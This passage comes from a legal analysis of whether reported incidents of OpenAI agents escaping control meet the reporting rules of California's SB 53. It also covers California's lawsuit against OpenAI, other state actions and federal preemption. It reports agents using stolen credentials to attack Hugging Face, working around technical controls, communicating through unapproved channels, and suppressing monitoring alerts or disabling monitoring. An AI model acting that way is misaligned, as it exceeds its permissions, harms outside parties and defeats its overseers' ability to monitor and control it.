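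Even without the exclusion, the attack meets the Californian definition only if the agents deceived OpenAI. Using stolen credentials deceives Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, and breaking through a faulty barrier needn't deceive anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI said agents could "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels". Hidden communication might be a deceptive technique, but the agents might have used an available channel without trying to hide it. On the publicly known facts, the attack therefore probably didn't meet the definition, though evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI could change that.

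A later incident may fit better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents weren't in an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and suppressing an alert can make a developer believe nothing is wrong. The state would still have to show that an agent actually suppressed alerts or disabled monitoring, and that doing so demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

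OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. If it was discovered that day and was reportable, California's deadline would have been 5 August. New York's would have been 24 July, had its Act been in force. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that requires neither deaths nor $1 billion in damage, would have ended on 26 July.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53's bar for reportable incidents as high. In a September order, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's hackings. By December the extension was still a proposal.

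### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs, in the weeks before an attack, that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over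 Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and the state could use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful. The complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" is close to SB 53's language. But the allegations that IBTimes UK lists under the Unfair Competition Law count concern misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems, and don't mention SB 53.

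Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident or find a precise promise in OpenAI's framework. A statement can generally be "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it, so SB 53's good-faith defence may not help OpenAI. The state can also ask for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models and for the company's profits from the alleged misconduct.

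The lawsuit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted every user whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, each would owe $2.5 billion.

The state also objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while it experiments with its models. But for capability evaluations, the Code requires signatories to give testers a version with few safeguards. If a court ordered OpenAI to keep every safeguard on, its tests would become less informative. An order to isolate and monitor the unprotected models would avoid this problem and better fit the state's main complaint.

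OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with the Attorney General. The state disputes that the effort was transparent, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has ruled on these claims.

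### Other enforcement

By December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known. The AI Office had sent requests for information but had fined nobody over an evaluation, and New York's Act had not yet taken effect.

Other states relied on general law too. A coalition of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In its letter, quoted by City & State PA, the coalition warned that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. At least eight states were also suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, but those cases concern the chatbot's responses, not tests for catastrophic risk.

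Four days before California sued, four organisations, including Public Citizen, filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable method to control their systems and "must be stopped". It cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That supports seeking a court order before harm occurs instead of damages afterwards.

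Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but these plaintiffs ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs under that law generally also have to show that they lost money or property, which is easier for Hugging Face than for an advocacy group worried about a future disaster.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law displaces it, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. But a state law remains in force until an attempt to override it succeeds.

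A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025, as the California Attorney General's Office notes. In September, the Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could use its own powers to override such laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected. An inquiry only collects views, so it did not change state laws.

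In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and look for other ways to discourage them. An executive order can't override a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force a year later, and developers that ignored it because of the order would have risked its penalties.

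California can also allow a federal rule to replace part of SB 53. If the state's Office of Emergency Services finds a federal incident-reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to its own, a developer may choose to follow that rule instead. Breaking the federal rule would then count as a violation of SB 53. New York's Act has a similar option.

If Congress overrode the state laws on frontier models, the effect on California's case against OpenAI would depend on the wording of the federal law. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it might leave the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in place, since both apply to any business.
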